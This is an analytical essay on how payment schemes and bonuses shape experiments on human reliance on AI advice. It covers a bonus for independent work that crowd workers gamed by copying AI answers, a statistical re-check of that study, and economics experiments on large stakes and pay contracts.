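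But the participant knows that the creature does not exist, and the worst outcome is a lost bonus and perhaps some embarrassment. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) points out that physicians change their behaviour when they perceive legal risk. They must also sometimes argue against an AI recommendation on a patient's behalf. A crowd worker who reads about a deadly disease has neither concern. The story may even encourage the wrong kind of caution. If the case sounds grave and the AI sounds expert, deferring to it can feel responsible, because the participant will never have to defend the diagnosis.

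The same limit applies to studies that ask people what they would do in an imagined situation. *The Effect of Type of Explanation on Algorithm Appreciation*, by Zhang, Werder and colleagues, used healthcare scenarios with 611 Americans to study three types of explanation and the role of perceived risk. *Explainable AI and stakes in medicine* (Baron, Latham and Varga, 2025) also studied explanations and stakes together with users. Scenarios can show which explanations people say they would accept when a decision sounds dangerous, but these judgments are hypothetical. Haduong and Smith raise a similar objection to an earlier study of responsibility, which asked managers with real responsibilities how they would behave instead of watching them decide.

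Raees and Papangelis warn that fictitious tasks may not represent real situations, especially when crowd workers do them with little at stake. Such a task is still fictitious when it involves a frightening illness.

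## Paying people to think for themselves, and how they gamed it

The experiments on stakes changed how much a right answer earned, but they paid the same whether people worked the answer out or took it from the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (FAccT 2026), Holstein, Hemmer, Satzger and Sun argue that paying this way leads even a perfectly rational person to rely on AI too much. They derived a rule for when such a person accepts AI advice, designed a bonus that should correct the problem, and tested the bonus on 180 crowd workers. Many workers seem to have collected it by entering the AI's answer.

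### When it pays to follow the weaker adviser

The rule turns the cost-benefit account from the maze studies into a formula. A person sees a case with AI advice and either accepts the advice or solves the case alone. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- P_AI, the chance that the AI is right
- P_H, the chance that the person is right when working alone
- γ, the reward for a right final answer
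- β, the penalty for a wrong one
- λ, the effort of solving the case, expressed as a sum of money

Accepting takes no effort. It earns γ when the AI is right and loses β when it is wrong, which on average comes to

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

Solving the case alone earns the same rewards and penalties at the person's own accuracy, minus the effort:

P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

A rational person accepts the advice when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β on each side cancels, and dividing by (γ + β) gives

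P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 74% of the time, solving a case feels like 1 cent's worth of effort, and mistakes carry no penalty. If a right answer earns 6 cents, the person does better by accepting the AI's answers whenever the AI's accuracy is above 0.80 − 1/6, or 63%. This AI is above that threshold, so the person accepts, which earns 4.44 cents on average, compared with 3.80 cents for solving the case after subtracting the effort. If a right answer earns 60 cents, the threshold rises to 78% and the person does better by solving the case. The switch comes at a reward of about 17 cents.

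The reward and the penalty enter the formula only as a sum, so a reward of 6 cents with a penalty of 54 cents gives the same threshold as a reward of 60 cents with no penalty.

The formula comes from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). They assumed that the person is equally accurate on every case, chooses whatever pays best on average, and correctly believes the AI's stated confidence. In one of their examples, the person never makes a mistake when working alone, solving a case costs half the reward, and the penalty for an error equals the reward. This person should still accept advice that is 75% likely to be right.

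Bansal and colleagues used the formula to design AI systems. If people solve the cases on which the AI is unsure, its accuracy matters only on the cases where they accept its advice. A designer may therefore do better with an AI that is less accurate overall but more often confident and right. They tested this on datasets about subjects such as credit and hospital deaths, simulating the person with a formula.

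Holstein and colleagues conclude instead that training people or explaining the AI's answers may not remove overreliance. They define overreliance as accepting advice when one's own judgment would be more accurate on average, which does not require a mistake in reasoning. A person can therefore rely too much on an AI that happens to be right, and a count of accepted wrong answers would not include that case.

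### A bonus for solving the case alone

Their remedy is a bonus, θ, which people earn only if they choose to solve a case and get it right. This adds P_H × θ to the average earnings from solving, and the threshold becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) ÷ (γ + β)

When the bonus θ equals λ ÷ P_H, the last term disappears, and people accept advice exactly when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. In the example, the bonus is 1 ÷ 0.80, or 1.25 cents. With a reward of 6 cents, solving now earns 0.80 × 7.25 − 1 = 4.80 cents, more than the 4.44 cents from accepting.

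Too large a bonus distorts the choice the other way. If the reward and the bonus are both 3 cents, the threshold in the example is 1.27. No probability is that high, so the person should solve the case even if the AI is always right. Setting the bonus correctly requires knowing how much effort a case takes and how likely the person is to get it right. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge both are hard to observe and vary between people and tasks.

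### Distorted pictures and three ways of paying

In the experiment, participants from Prolific sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. Each picture came with the AI's answer and its confidence on a four-step scale from very low to very high, but no explanation. Participants could accept the answer or press a button to solve the picture themselves, which hid the AI's answer and showed the 16 categories. They had five minutes for up to 30 pictures, so spending longer on one picture left less time for the others.

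The researchers chose the 30 pictures using labels that six people had earlier given to each one. The AI was right and most people were wrong on ten pictures, the reverse was true on another ten, and the two did about equally well on the rest. The AI and the people were each right on about half of the 30. Always accepting the AI's answers would therefore give about 50% accuracy, while someone who always knew whether to accept the AI's answer or solve the task themselves could reach about 83%.

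Everyone received £1 for taking part. Sixty people worked under each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum extra payment of £1.80:

| | Right answer after accepting | Right answer after choosing to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6p | 6p |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 6p |
| Targeted bonus, AI less than 50% confident | 3p | 9p |
| Targeted bonus, AI at least 50% confident | 3p | 3p |

To keep the maximum pay equal, the experiment halved the ordinary reward in both bonus schemes. On pictures without a bonus, participants in the targeted scheme therefore had half as much to gain from a right answer as baseline participants. According to the formula, this should have made them more willing to accept the AI's answer.

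The researchers set the fixed bonus so that always solving and always accepting would both earn about 45p. They expected a picture to take 20 seconds to solve, so someone who solved everything would finish 15 pictures, while someone who accepted every answer would finish all 30. But participants in this group rarely pressed "accept" and still finished 26.9 pictures on average, at about 11 seconds each, so the bonus was more generous than the researchers had intended.

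### Fewer clicks on "accept"

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance, which Holstein and colleagues measured as the share of pictures on which people accepted the AI's answer without choosing to solve:

| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Reliance, all pictures | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Reliance where the AI was right and most people wrong | 73% | 30% | 52% |
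| Reliance where the AI was wrong and most people right | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Accuracy, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Most of the drop in reliance came on pictures where accepting the AI's answer was the better choice. Under the fixed bonus, reliance fell by 44 percentage points where the AI was stronger and by 7 where it was weaker. The targeted bonus did better, with falls of 21 and 9 points. Baseline participants had already rejected most of the bad answers, probably because the screen showed the AI's confidence, so there was little overreliance left to remove.

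Accuracy barely changed. It was highest under the targeted bonus, but people found the task more mentally demanding and finished fewer pictures. Multiplying accuracy by the number of pictures finished gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes under the targeted bonus, 16.3 at baseline and 17.0 under the fixed bonus. An employer who wants the most right answers in a given time might therefore prefer the fixed bonus, even though its accuracy was the lowest.

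### Entering the AI's answer to collect the bonus

The bonus went to anyone who pressed the solve button and then gave the right answer, even if the AI had just shown it. A participant only had to remember one word from the previous screen. Holstein and colleagues counted how often people chose to solve a picture and then submitted the AI's answer. The rate was 17% at baseline, 45% with the fixed bonus and 32% with the targeted one. The paper does not state whether these are shares of all pictures or only of those that people chose to solve. One participant admitted to solving pictures for the bonus even when the AI was right.

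The formula leaves out a third option, copying the AI's answer, which defeats the purpose of the bonus. In the example with the 1.25-cent bonus, the person earns 4.44 cents on average by accepting, 4.80 by solving (after subtracting the effort), and 0.74 × 7.25 = 5.37 by entering the AI's answer as their own. Copying therefore pays best unless the extra click feels like more than half a cent's worth of work. The person then gives the same answer as they would without the bonus, and the study pays more for it. To make solving pay better than copying, the bonus would have to be nearly 11 cents instead of 1.25.

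Some of the matching answers were probably honest. The AI was right on half of the pictures, and anyone who recognised those pictures would have given the same answer. Another participant described taking the bonus when already fairly sure of the answer and the AI agreed, which is not thoughtless copying. But the results on ten pictures, which the researchers had picked because most people got them wrong without help, suggest that much of the improvement came from the AI's answer. Assuming that accepted answers on these pictures were always right, people who chose to solve them were right about 30% of the time at baseline and 77% under the fixed bonus. Harder thinking alone is unlikely to explain that jump.

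Gaming brought no advantage in the baseline scheme, but it could bring some in the targeted scheme, where half of the pictures carried a 6p bonus. Holstein and colleagues write that it brought none in either. The targeted scheme was harder to exploit because it offered the bonus only where the AI was likely to be wrong. A participant who copies an answer that is 87.5% likely to be right earns an extra 2.6p on average under the fixed bonus and nothing extra under the targeted one. Copying an answer that is 12.5% likely to be right earns an extra 0.75p on average under the targeted bonus, but a participant who can see the picture can usually do better by thinking.

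Copying also makes the reliance figures less trustworthy, because the researchers counted a copied answer as a picture solved alone. The rate at which people pressed "accept" fell from 51% to 13%, but part of that drop may be people who copied the AI's answer instead. A scheme could make copying harder by showing only the AI's confidence until the person has chosen whether to solve the picture, then revealing the answer only to those who accept it. The experiment did not try this.

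### Checking the accuracy result

The paper reports that the targeted bonus raised accuracy significantly (t = 5.04, p < 0.001) and the fixed bonus lowered it significantly (t = −6.01, p < 0.001). These figures do not fit the size of the differences. The t value is a difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction normally count as significant. The paper also gives d, the difference divided by how much people vary. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the formula that connects the two for separate groups of n₁ and n₂ people:

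d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 60 people in each group, the square root is 0.183. A d of 0.087 therefore implies a t of about 0.48, roughly a tenth of the reported value, and a p-value of about 0.6. The same conversion for the main results gives:

| Compared with baseline | Reported d | Reported t | t implied by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fixed bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, targeted bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
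| Accuracy where the AI was wrong, targeted bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Reliance, fixed bonus | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Reliance, targeted bonus | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Reliance where the AI was wrong, fixed bonus | −0.27 | −13.1 | −1.5 |
| Reliance where the AI was wrong, targeted bonus | −0.45 | −20.3 | −2.4 |

The likely cause is in the paper's appendix. Because some people finished more pictures than others, Holstein and colleagues gave each participant a weight of n ÷ (p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of pictures and p is the participant's accuracy or reliance. A person who finished 25 pictures with 64% accuracy gets a weight of about 109. This is a reasonable way to give more influence to more precise results, but some software treats weights as numbers of people. *Source code for statsmodels.stats.weightstats* (josef-pktd, 2010) documents a common test for the programming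 language Python in which the weights are supposed to add up to the sample size. Weights of 109 would make 60 people count as more than 6,500 and inflate t by the square root of 109, about 10.4. The reported t values for accuracy are too large by similar factors, 10.6 and 10.9, but this explanation remains a guess because the paper does not name its software.

The weights also affect the averages. Before the researchers trimmed the most extreme weights, someone who accepted 12 of 25 answers got a weight of about 100, while someone who accepted only one got about 650. This gives extra influence to people who almost never accepted advice. *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* (2024), a statistics tutorial, shows that the estimated variance shrinks as a proportion approaches 0 or 1, which can bias a weighted average. A plain average of reliance on the three kinds of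 picture gives about 48% at baseline, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one. These are smaller drops than the published averages show (51%, 13% and 20%).

The drop in reliance and the rise in answers that matched the AI's under the fixed bonus both hold after the two corrections. The rise has a d of 1.68, which implies a t of about 9. The differences in the number of pictures finished (p = 0.023) and in mental load (p = 0.027) did not involve the weights.

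The effects on accuracy are not statistically significant. The one-point gain from the targeted bonus has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +5 points, and detecting a gain that small would take about 2,100 people per group. On the pictures where the AI was wrong, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. The researchers consider this gain the most important, and it may be real, but with a t of 1.4 it could easily be chance.

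The evidence that the bonuses reduced overreliance is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. People accepted the AI's wrong answers less often under the targeted bonus, but the difference was barely significant (t = 2.4), and the fixed bonus made no significant difference. Neither result includes wrong answers that people copied through the solve screen.

### What the formula leaves out

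The formula has no term for explanations. An explanation that makes advice easier to check could lower λ, and one that adds information about the case could raise P_H. But a persuasive explanation could make the AI seem more accurate than it is and lead people to accept more of its advice. Holstein and colleagues suggest combining bonuses with explanations in future work. Their own results do not show whether explanations would make a bonus more or less effective.

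Accountability would change the penalties. The formula applies the same penalty β to a mistake whether the person followed the AI or overruled it, but an employer or a court may judge the two differently. In the earlier example, suppose the reward is 6 cents, solving takes no effort, and a mistake costs 2 cents if the person made it alone but nothing if they followed the AI. Solving then earns 4.40 cents and accepting earns 4.44, so the person accepts the AI's answer to avoid blame, even though the AI is less accurate than they are. If following a wrong AI brought more blame than overruling a right one, the same person would solve more cases alone.

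Holstein and colleagues expect the distortion to be greatest in work such as medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where heavy caseloads make it harder to put effort into each decision. These workplaces often record individual decisions and later learn the outcomes, so an employer could in principle pay a bonus for independent work, though fixed salaries would make one harder to introduce.

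The formula also assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* shows how badly people can misjudge this accuracy. Participants answered hard questions about details in films, with access to an AI that was almost always wrong. In the third of the paper's five experiments, access to the AI raised average confidence in answers from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

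Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. As the formula implies, they asked the AI for help less often, but only slightly, on an average of 4.93 of six questions instead of 5.44. When a later experiment reminded people of the payments before every question, average requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53. Someone who believes the AI is far more accurate has reason to follow it at any reward, because they would expect to get more answers right that way even if thinking for themselves took no effort.

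Higher rewards can even make decisions worse if people overestimate their own ability. Suppose the person in the example believes that P_H is 0.80 when it is really 0.60. At 6 cents, the person accepts the AI's advice and is right 74% of the time. At 60 cents, the person puts in the effort to work alone and is right only 60% of the time. This may be one reason bonuses have had mixed effects. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, workers with AI help were slightly less accurate when they could earn a bonus, though the difference was not significant in either of the two versions tested.

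### What the formula implies about flat pay

Under flat pay, γ + β is close to zero, so λ ÷ (γ + β) becomes very large. In the example, the threshold falls below zero when the reward is less than 1.25 cents. Solving the case then isn't worth the effort even if the AI is always wrong, so a person who cared only about money would accept every answer.

Real participants do not behave like this. In the food-plate experiment, people on flat pay rejected roughly half of the AI's wrong answers. Like the maze participants, they must have had reasons other than money to be right. These reasons act like a reward, so γ + β is not really zero. But the researchers neither set nor measured its value, which may differ between people, tasks and recruitment platforms.

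The maze studies' account implied that low pay can hide or exaggerate an explanation's value, and the formula shows when. Suppose an explanation cuts the effort in the example from 1 cent to half a cent. If being right is worth 6 cents to the person, the threshold rises from 0.63 to 0.72. At 60 cents it moves by less than one percentage point, and at half a cent it stays below zero, so the person accepts everything with or without the explanation. The explanation therefore matters most at moderate rewards, and a flat-pay study does not measure how much being right is worth to its participants.

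## Larger sums and pay contracts: evidence from economics

The bonuses in studies of AI advice are small. Participants earned $4 for a perfect block of the better-paid mazes, and people predicting speed dates got 10 cents for each right answer. Many participants may not think harder for sums like these, and if so, the experiments give little evidence of what higher stakes would do. Economists have long criticized psychologists' experiments on errors in reasoning for the same reason. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this criticism in *Cognitive Biases* by offering more than a month's income for a right answer.

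### A month's income for one answer

The researchers could afford such a bonus because they worked in Nairobi, with 1,236 university students. The standard bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, and the large one was 13,000 shillings, about $130, or 108% of the median participant's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. Adjusted for living standards, the bonuses were equivalent to about $23.50 and $2,350 in the United States. After this adjustment, even the standard bonus was worth more than the bonuses in the mazes, the speed-dating task or Johnson's study of invented creatures.

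Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. A screen then announced the bonus, and the student answered two questions of a different kind. The researchers picked one of these two answers at random and paid the bonus if it was right. They randomly assigned sessions to the standard or the large bonus. The instructions stressed that everything in them was true, and about two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact amount of the bonus.

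The questions came from four well-known lines of research on faulty reasoning, and two of them appeared in both an abstract and a more intuitive version.

In one problem about base rates, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The task is to estimate how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive, as do about 950 of the 9,900 healthy women. The answer is 80 ÷ 1,030, or about 8%, but most people give a much higher figure. The intuitive version of the problem gave the numbers as counts of women and added a diagram. A radiologist who gets an AI's alarm about a rare disease faces the same calculation.

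In the card problem, a friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the student must turn over only those that could prove the claim false, which are the 8 and the brown card. In the intuitive version, which has the same logic, the student must choose which customers in a bar to check for under-age drinking.

Questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10, which would make the bat cost 110 and the total 120.

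Finally, students estimated quantities such as the time light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, after comparing each with an irrelevant number based on their year of birth. Estimates tend to shift towards such a number, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

### More time, mostly the same mistakes

The large bonus made the students work longer on every type of question. On average they spent 72 seconds more per question than students with the standard bonus, an increase of 39%. Accuracy is another matter:

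| Question | Extra time with the large bonus | Right answers with the standard bonus | Change with the large bonus | Largest gain compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, percentages | 47% | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, counts and diagram | 52% | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 30% | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
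| Cards, drinking age | 28% | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The large bonus did not weaken anchoring. Raising the irrelevant number by 10 raised the average estimate by 4.9 with the standard bonus and by 5.1 with the large one. The results for the two abstract versions rule out all but small gains, while those for the intuitive versions do not rule out a useful improvement.

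Students spent no measurable extra time with the standard bonus than with no bonus, and their accuracy differed little. This comparison is weaker because every student worked without a bonus first, so practice or tiredness may have hidden an effect. Still, it supports the suspicion that ordinary bonuses often have little effect.

Enke and colleagues conclude that the students often lacked the right way of looking at the problem, which extra time does not give them. Within each pay level, students who spent a minute longer on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. On the card problems and the Cognitive Reflection Test, students rated their confidence in their answers at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and the large bonus barely changed these ratings. The students may have known that the extra time had not helped, or they may have felt sure from the start.

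How a question was presented mattered more than the money. With the standard bonus, students solved the base-rate problems 11% of the time when they saw percentages and 25% when they saw counts and a diagram. On the card task, the drinking-age version raised success from 19% to 59%.

The results surprised specialists. Sixty-eight forecasters, mostly experimental economists, had predicted that performance would rise by about 25% from no bonus to the standard bonus and by another 25% from the standard to the large one. But they correctly predicted that the mistakes would not disappear.

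The students could gain a month's income, but they lost nothing by answering wrongly, and nobody else's health depended on their answers. They also answered only two questions for a bonus, without feedback, so we cannot tell from the experiment how high pay would affect people who practise a task for months. Nor did the students have an adviser. People who have one can also improve in response to a bonus by following advice that is better than their own judgment.

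### Pricing apartments under three contracts

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026) compared pay contracts in a study of 1,489 participants, who estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About a third worked alone. The others made a first estimate, saw the estimate of a model trained on real listings, and then gave a final one. Some participants received fixed pay, some received performance pay, and some competed in a tournament, where pay depends on doing better than others.

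The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who first says 60, sees advice of 100 and settles on 80 has moved half the way, a reliance of 50%. Compared with fixed pay, both contracts increased the time people took and their reliance on the AI:

| Apartments | Performance pay: extra time | Performance pay: extra reliance | Tournament: extra time | Tournament: extra reliance |
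|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 s | 14 points | 20 s | 5 points |
| Second to fifth | 8 s | 9 points | 5 s | 6 points |
| Sixth to tenth | 4 s | 9 points | 4 s | 7 points |

The time differences of 4 and 5 seconds and the tournament's 5-point rise in reliance could be due to chance, but the other differences are significant at the 5% level. The increase in time mostly faded, but the increase in reliance lasted.

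Relying more on this AI was sensible. In a regression on the real prices, the best weighted average of the two estimates put about 94% of the weight on the AI's estimate and 6% on the person's own. These participants were therefore much more likely to rely on the AI too little than too much, unlike people in experiments where the AI errs on half of the cases.

More reliance on the advice should have made the final estimates more accurate, but any gain was too small to detect. On the last five apartments, having advice cut the error by about 24 points on the researchers' measure. Performance pay changed the error by less than 0.1 points and the tournament changed it by 1.2, but neither effect was significant. The researchers suspect that differences in people's first estimates and in how they used the advice hid the benefit. An earlier abstract of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust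 in AI*, reported that incentives improved performance, but the abstract of the 2024 working paper does not include that claim.

The additional effort did not improve people's own judgment either. With plain AI advice, participants on performance pay spent about 7 seconds more per apartment than those on fixed pay, and 6 of those seconds went into the first estimate, before the advice appeared. Their first estimates were no more accurate.

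### When pay made people abandon a useful rule

By contrast, two older experiments found that financial incentives could undermine the benefit of a decision aid (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986, *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*; Ashton, 1990, *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*). In Greiner and colleagues' summary, the incentives seem to have encouraged people to put in unproductive effort instead of relying on the aid.

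Trying harder can lower accuracy when some errors are unavoidable. Suppose a rule answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and nobody can do better. Someone who always follows it will also be right 70% of the time. Someone eager for a bonus may try to spot the exceptions. If they overrule it in 30% of cases but can't tell which ones are exceptions, their accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

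The order of the steps might explain why pay had opposite effects on reliance. In the formula that Holstein and colleagues use, solving a case takes effort and accepting advice takes none, so a larger reward can only make people accept less. That fits the older findings. Greiner and colleagues' participants, however, had already produced an estimate when the advice arrived. The easy option was then to leave it alone, and revising it took a little extra effort. If λ stands for the effort of revising, a rational person takes the advice when

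P_AI ≥ P_H + λ ÷ (γ + β)

When revising an answer takes effort, a larger reward makes people accept the AI's advice more often. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and revising feels like 1 cent's worth of effort. If a correct answer earns 6 cents, the AI would have to be right 77% of the time to be worth following, so the person keeps their first answer. At 60 cents, the threshold falls to 62% and the person switches.

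This is a conjecture. Participants on performance pay spent less than a second longer on their final estimates, so there is little direct evidence that they put more effort into revising.

Beliefs about the adviser may matter as well. A larger reward gives people more reason to rely on whichever source they think is better. If the 1986 participants thought they could beat a simple rule, pay would have made them rely on it less, whereas it would make people who expect an AI to be good rely on it more. Some people now expect too much of algorithms. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) had participants buy advice for forecasting share prices, and the forecasts affected their earnings. Participants offered the most for an algorithm's advice, although it was no better than that of financial experts or peers, and they paid more than the advice was worth to them.

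Overconfidence alone does not explain the difference. Greiner and colleagues classed 641 of the people who received advice as overconfident. Performance pay still raised reliance by about 8 points in this group, compared with about 15 points among the other 348, though the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

### The dispute over payment

Economists usually pay experiment participants for performance, while psychologists usually offer flat pay or course credit. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found no published experiment without performance pay. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, examined 186 studies that could have used performance pay, all from a leading journal on decision making. Only 48 used it, and only 10 of those tested its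 effect, which ranged from small to very large.

Economists assume that people avoid careful thought unless it earns them something. They also expect payment to make answers less erratic, and money is easier to measure than other rewards. Many psychologists, by contrast, presume that participants are cooperative and already want to do well. Money can displace some of that motivation. In Greiner and colleagues' experiment, people without advice enjoyed the task less under performance pay than under fixed pay, and less still in the tournament.

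Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments and found that the most common result was no effect of pay on average performance, although higher pay usually reduced the variation between answers. Performance often improved in judgment tasks that respond to effort. Less variation makes real differences easier to detect, even when the average doesn't change. If higher pay reduced the standard deviation of people's scores by a fifth, a study could detect the same effect with about a third fewer participants.

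Hertwig and Ortmann propose a "do-it-both-ways" rule, under which researchers run an experiment both with and without performance pay. Jain and colleagues did this in a fact-checking study and Yin and colleagues in a speed-dating study, but most studies of AI explanations use one pay scheme. Following the rule properly requires a large sample, because finding out whether pay changes the effect of an explanation takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from the explanation alone.

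### Effort and what people can do with it

Camerer and Hogarth compare thinking to production, with effort as the labour and knowledge and skill as the capital. Pay can increase effort, but the result also depends on knowledge, skill and the task. For example, someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result can spend twice as long on the problem and still get it wrong.

The same distinction helps sort the experiments on AI advice. Pay works by increasing effort, and effort improves decisions only where people can use it to reach a better answer. They could in the mazes, but with fake reviews and in Johnson's study they deliberated longer without deciding better. Small bonuses may not increase effort, and the standard bonus in Nairobi seems not to have done so. The large bonus there did increase effort, but it mostly failed to improve decisions.

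Neither the economists' experiments nor the older ones on decision rules tested AI explanations, but they suggest two ways in which pay and explanations could interact. An explanation might help people use their effort, much as counts and a diagram made the base-rate problems easier, and then it could help more when people are paid to try. Or it might only encourage them to follow the AI. Greiner and colleagues told some participants that human experts had contributed to the advice, which described its source but didn't justify any particular price. On the first apartment, this information raised reliance by about 9 points under fixed pay and lowered it by about 2 under performance pay.

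## What studies usually pay, and whether participants know the goal

How researchers pay participants can change what a study of AI advice finds, so readers need to know the pay scheme and what participants thought they were supposed to achieve. Reviews suggest that published papers often do not report this, and that participants often did not know the goal.

### What papers report about pay

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. They screened the papers that Lai and colleagues had collected up to 2021, then searched six conferences for papers up to November 2023. They left out studies whose only participants were employees or students.

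| What the paper mentions | Papers out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Base pay and a bonus | 47 |
| Base pay only | 36 |
| A bonus only | 5 |
| Nothing about pay | 8 |
| A purpose for the incentives | 36 |
| What the incentives may have done to the results | 12 |
| How the researchers explained the scheme to participants | 5 |

Kaur and colleagues count 41 papers with base pay only. But they also count 83 papers that mention base pay, and 47 of those mention a bonus too, which leaves 36, not 41.

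About half of the papers mention a bonus, though some of these bonuses only rewarded people for finishing an optional survey. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts. A few cited a minimum wage or the platform's recommended rate, and some ran a pilot study to find out how long the task took.

Most researchers who explained why they used incentives wanted to make the experiment more like real life, for example to "simulate stakes". Few checked whether the money had that effect. The few studies that varied the bonus got conflicting results, as the maze and speed-dating experiments did.

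Studies gave even less attention to whether participants understood the payment scheme. One team explained its payment rule in a tutorial and tested whether participants had understood it. Another told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, then paid everyone the $2.

### What different bonuses reward

Most bonuses depend on accuracy, but researchers calculate them in different ways, and each gives participants a different reason to follow or reject advice.

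In one of the 97 papers, participants earned $1 for the task and another $5 if they got more than 65% of the answers right. They had no AI advice. When participants do have advice, such a bonus can reward agreeing with all of it, as Johnson's threshold bonus may have done, even when they have good reason to doubt some of the answers. Suppose the AI is right on 15 of 20 yes-or-no cases. Someone who always agrees with it scores 75% and is certain to get the $5. Someone who overrules it on four doubtful cases, and is right to do so 60% of the time, gets 15.8 answers right on average. But that person also has an 18% chance of getting fewer than the 14 right answers needed for the bonus, so a participant who wants the money does better to agree every time.

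Agreeing is still attractive when the AI's score is not fixed in advance. If the AI has a 75% chance of being right on each case, someone who always agrees will earn the bonus 79% of the time, compared with 42% for someone who works alone and is right 65% of the time. If the threshold is set above the AI's accuracy, participants can no longer rely on agreeing to earn the bonus, but those who doubt that they can reach the threshold may stop trying.

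A tournament can have the opposite effect. One paper paid bonuses only to the two people who had made the most virtual money. If most participants in the 20-case example accept all the advice, they will tie on 15. Someone who overrules the AI on four cases by tossing a coin has a 31% chance of scoring at least 17. Disagreeing at random therefore improves the chance of winning without improving average accuracy. But people may not reason this way. In the apartment-pricing study by Greiner and colleagues, the tournament made people rely on the AI more.

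Some researchers penalize wrong answers, for example by paying 5 cents for a right answer and deducting 2 cents for a wrong one. In the formula Holstein and colleagues use, this gives people the same incentive to work as paying 7 cents for a right answer with no penalty. The penalty does not discourage guessing, because a coin toss on a yes-or-no question still earns 1.5 cents on average.

Another method is to pick one prediction at random and pay $1 if it is right. With 20 predictions, each correct one is worth 5 cents on average, and participants have as much reason to care about the last as the first. Kaur and colleagues warn that the luck involved may discourage people who perform well.

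### Choosing a scheme on purpose

Kaur and colleagues propose a procedure for designing payment, which they call the Incentive-Tuning Framework:

1. Decide what the payment is for, such as fair compensation, careful reading or accurate decisions.
2. Set the base pay, taking into account the minimum wage, the platform's recommended rate, similar studies and the difficulty of the task. A pilot study can show how long the task takes and whether people think the pay is fair.
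3. Decide whether to add a bonus. If so, choose the total amount, the behaviour that earns it, the way to measure that behaviour, and the rule that converts the measurement into money.
4. Ask participants afterwards whether the pay was fair and whether the bonus motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results, and discuss this in the paper.

They also offer a template for reporting these choices and a public collection of schemes from earlier papers.

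They try out the procedure on a trip-planning study that paid £8 an hour plus £0.20 for each accurate answer. Participants earned £8.44 an hour on average, so the bonus seems to have added only about 5% to their pay. Kaur and colleagues considered paying extra for right answers on cases where the AI was wrong, to discourage people from just agreeing with it. They decided against it because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI, and the extra pay would have rewarded the behaviour under study. The same reservation applies to the bonus that Holstein and colleagues paid for solving cases alone. A study with that bonus can show how to change people's reliance on AI, but not how much they rely on it without the bonus.

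Their other example is a study of hate speech that asked people 40 questions about how harmful a wrong decision by a machine would be. A bonus for accuracy made no sense because the researchers wanted people's own views. Kaur and colleagues suggest a small bonus for correctly answering questions about the instructions instead.

Nobody has yet tested whether the procedure leads to better studies. Kaur and colleagues leave that to future research and say they do not know how strongly a well-designed scheme would influence behaviour.

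### What a participant needs to know

A bonus for good decisions is of little use if participants cannot work out what a good decision is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers may call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to identify the best one. They start by defining a decision problem, using the example of a person who must decide whether to book a flight:

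- The uncertain state is the fact that the person does not yet know, which is whether the flight will be delayed.
- The signal is the information the person sees, such as the airline, the route and an AI's prediction.
- The action is the choice, to book or not to book.
- The scoring rule gives each combination of action and state a value.

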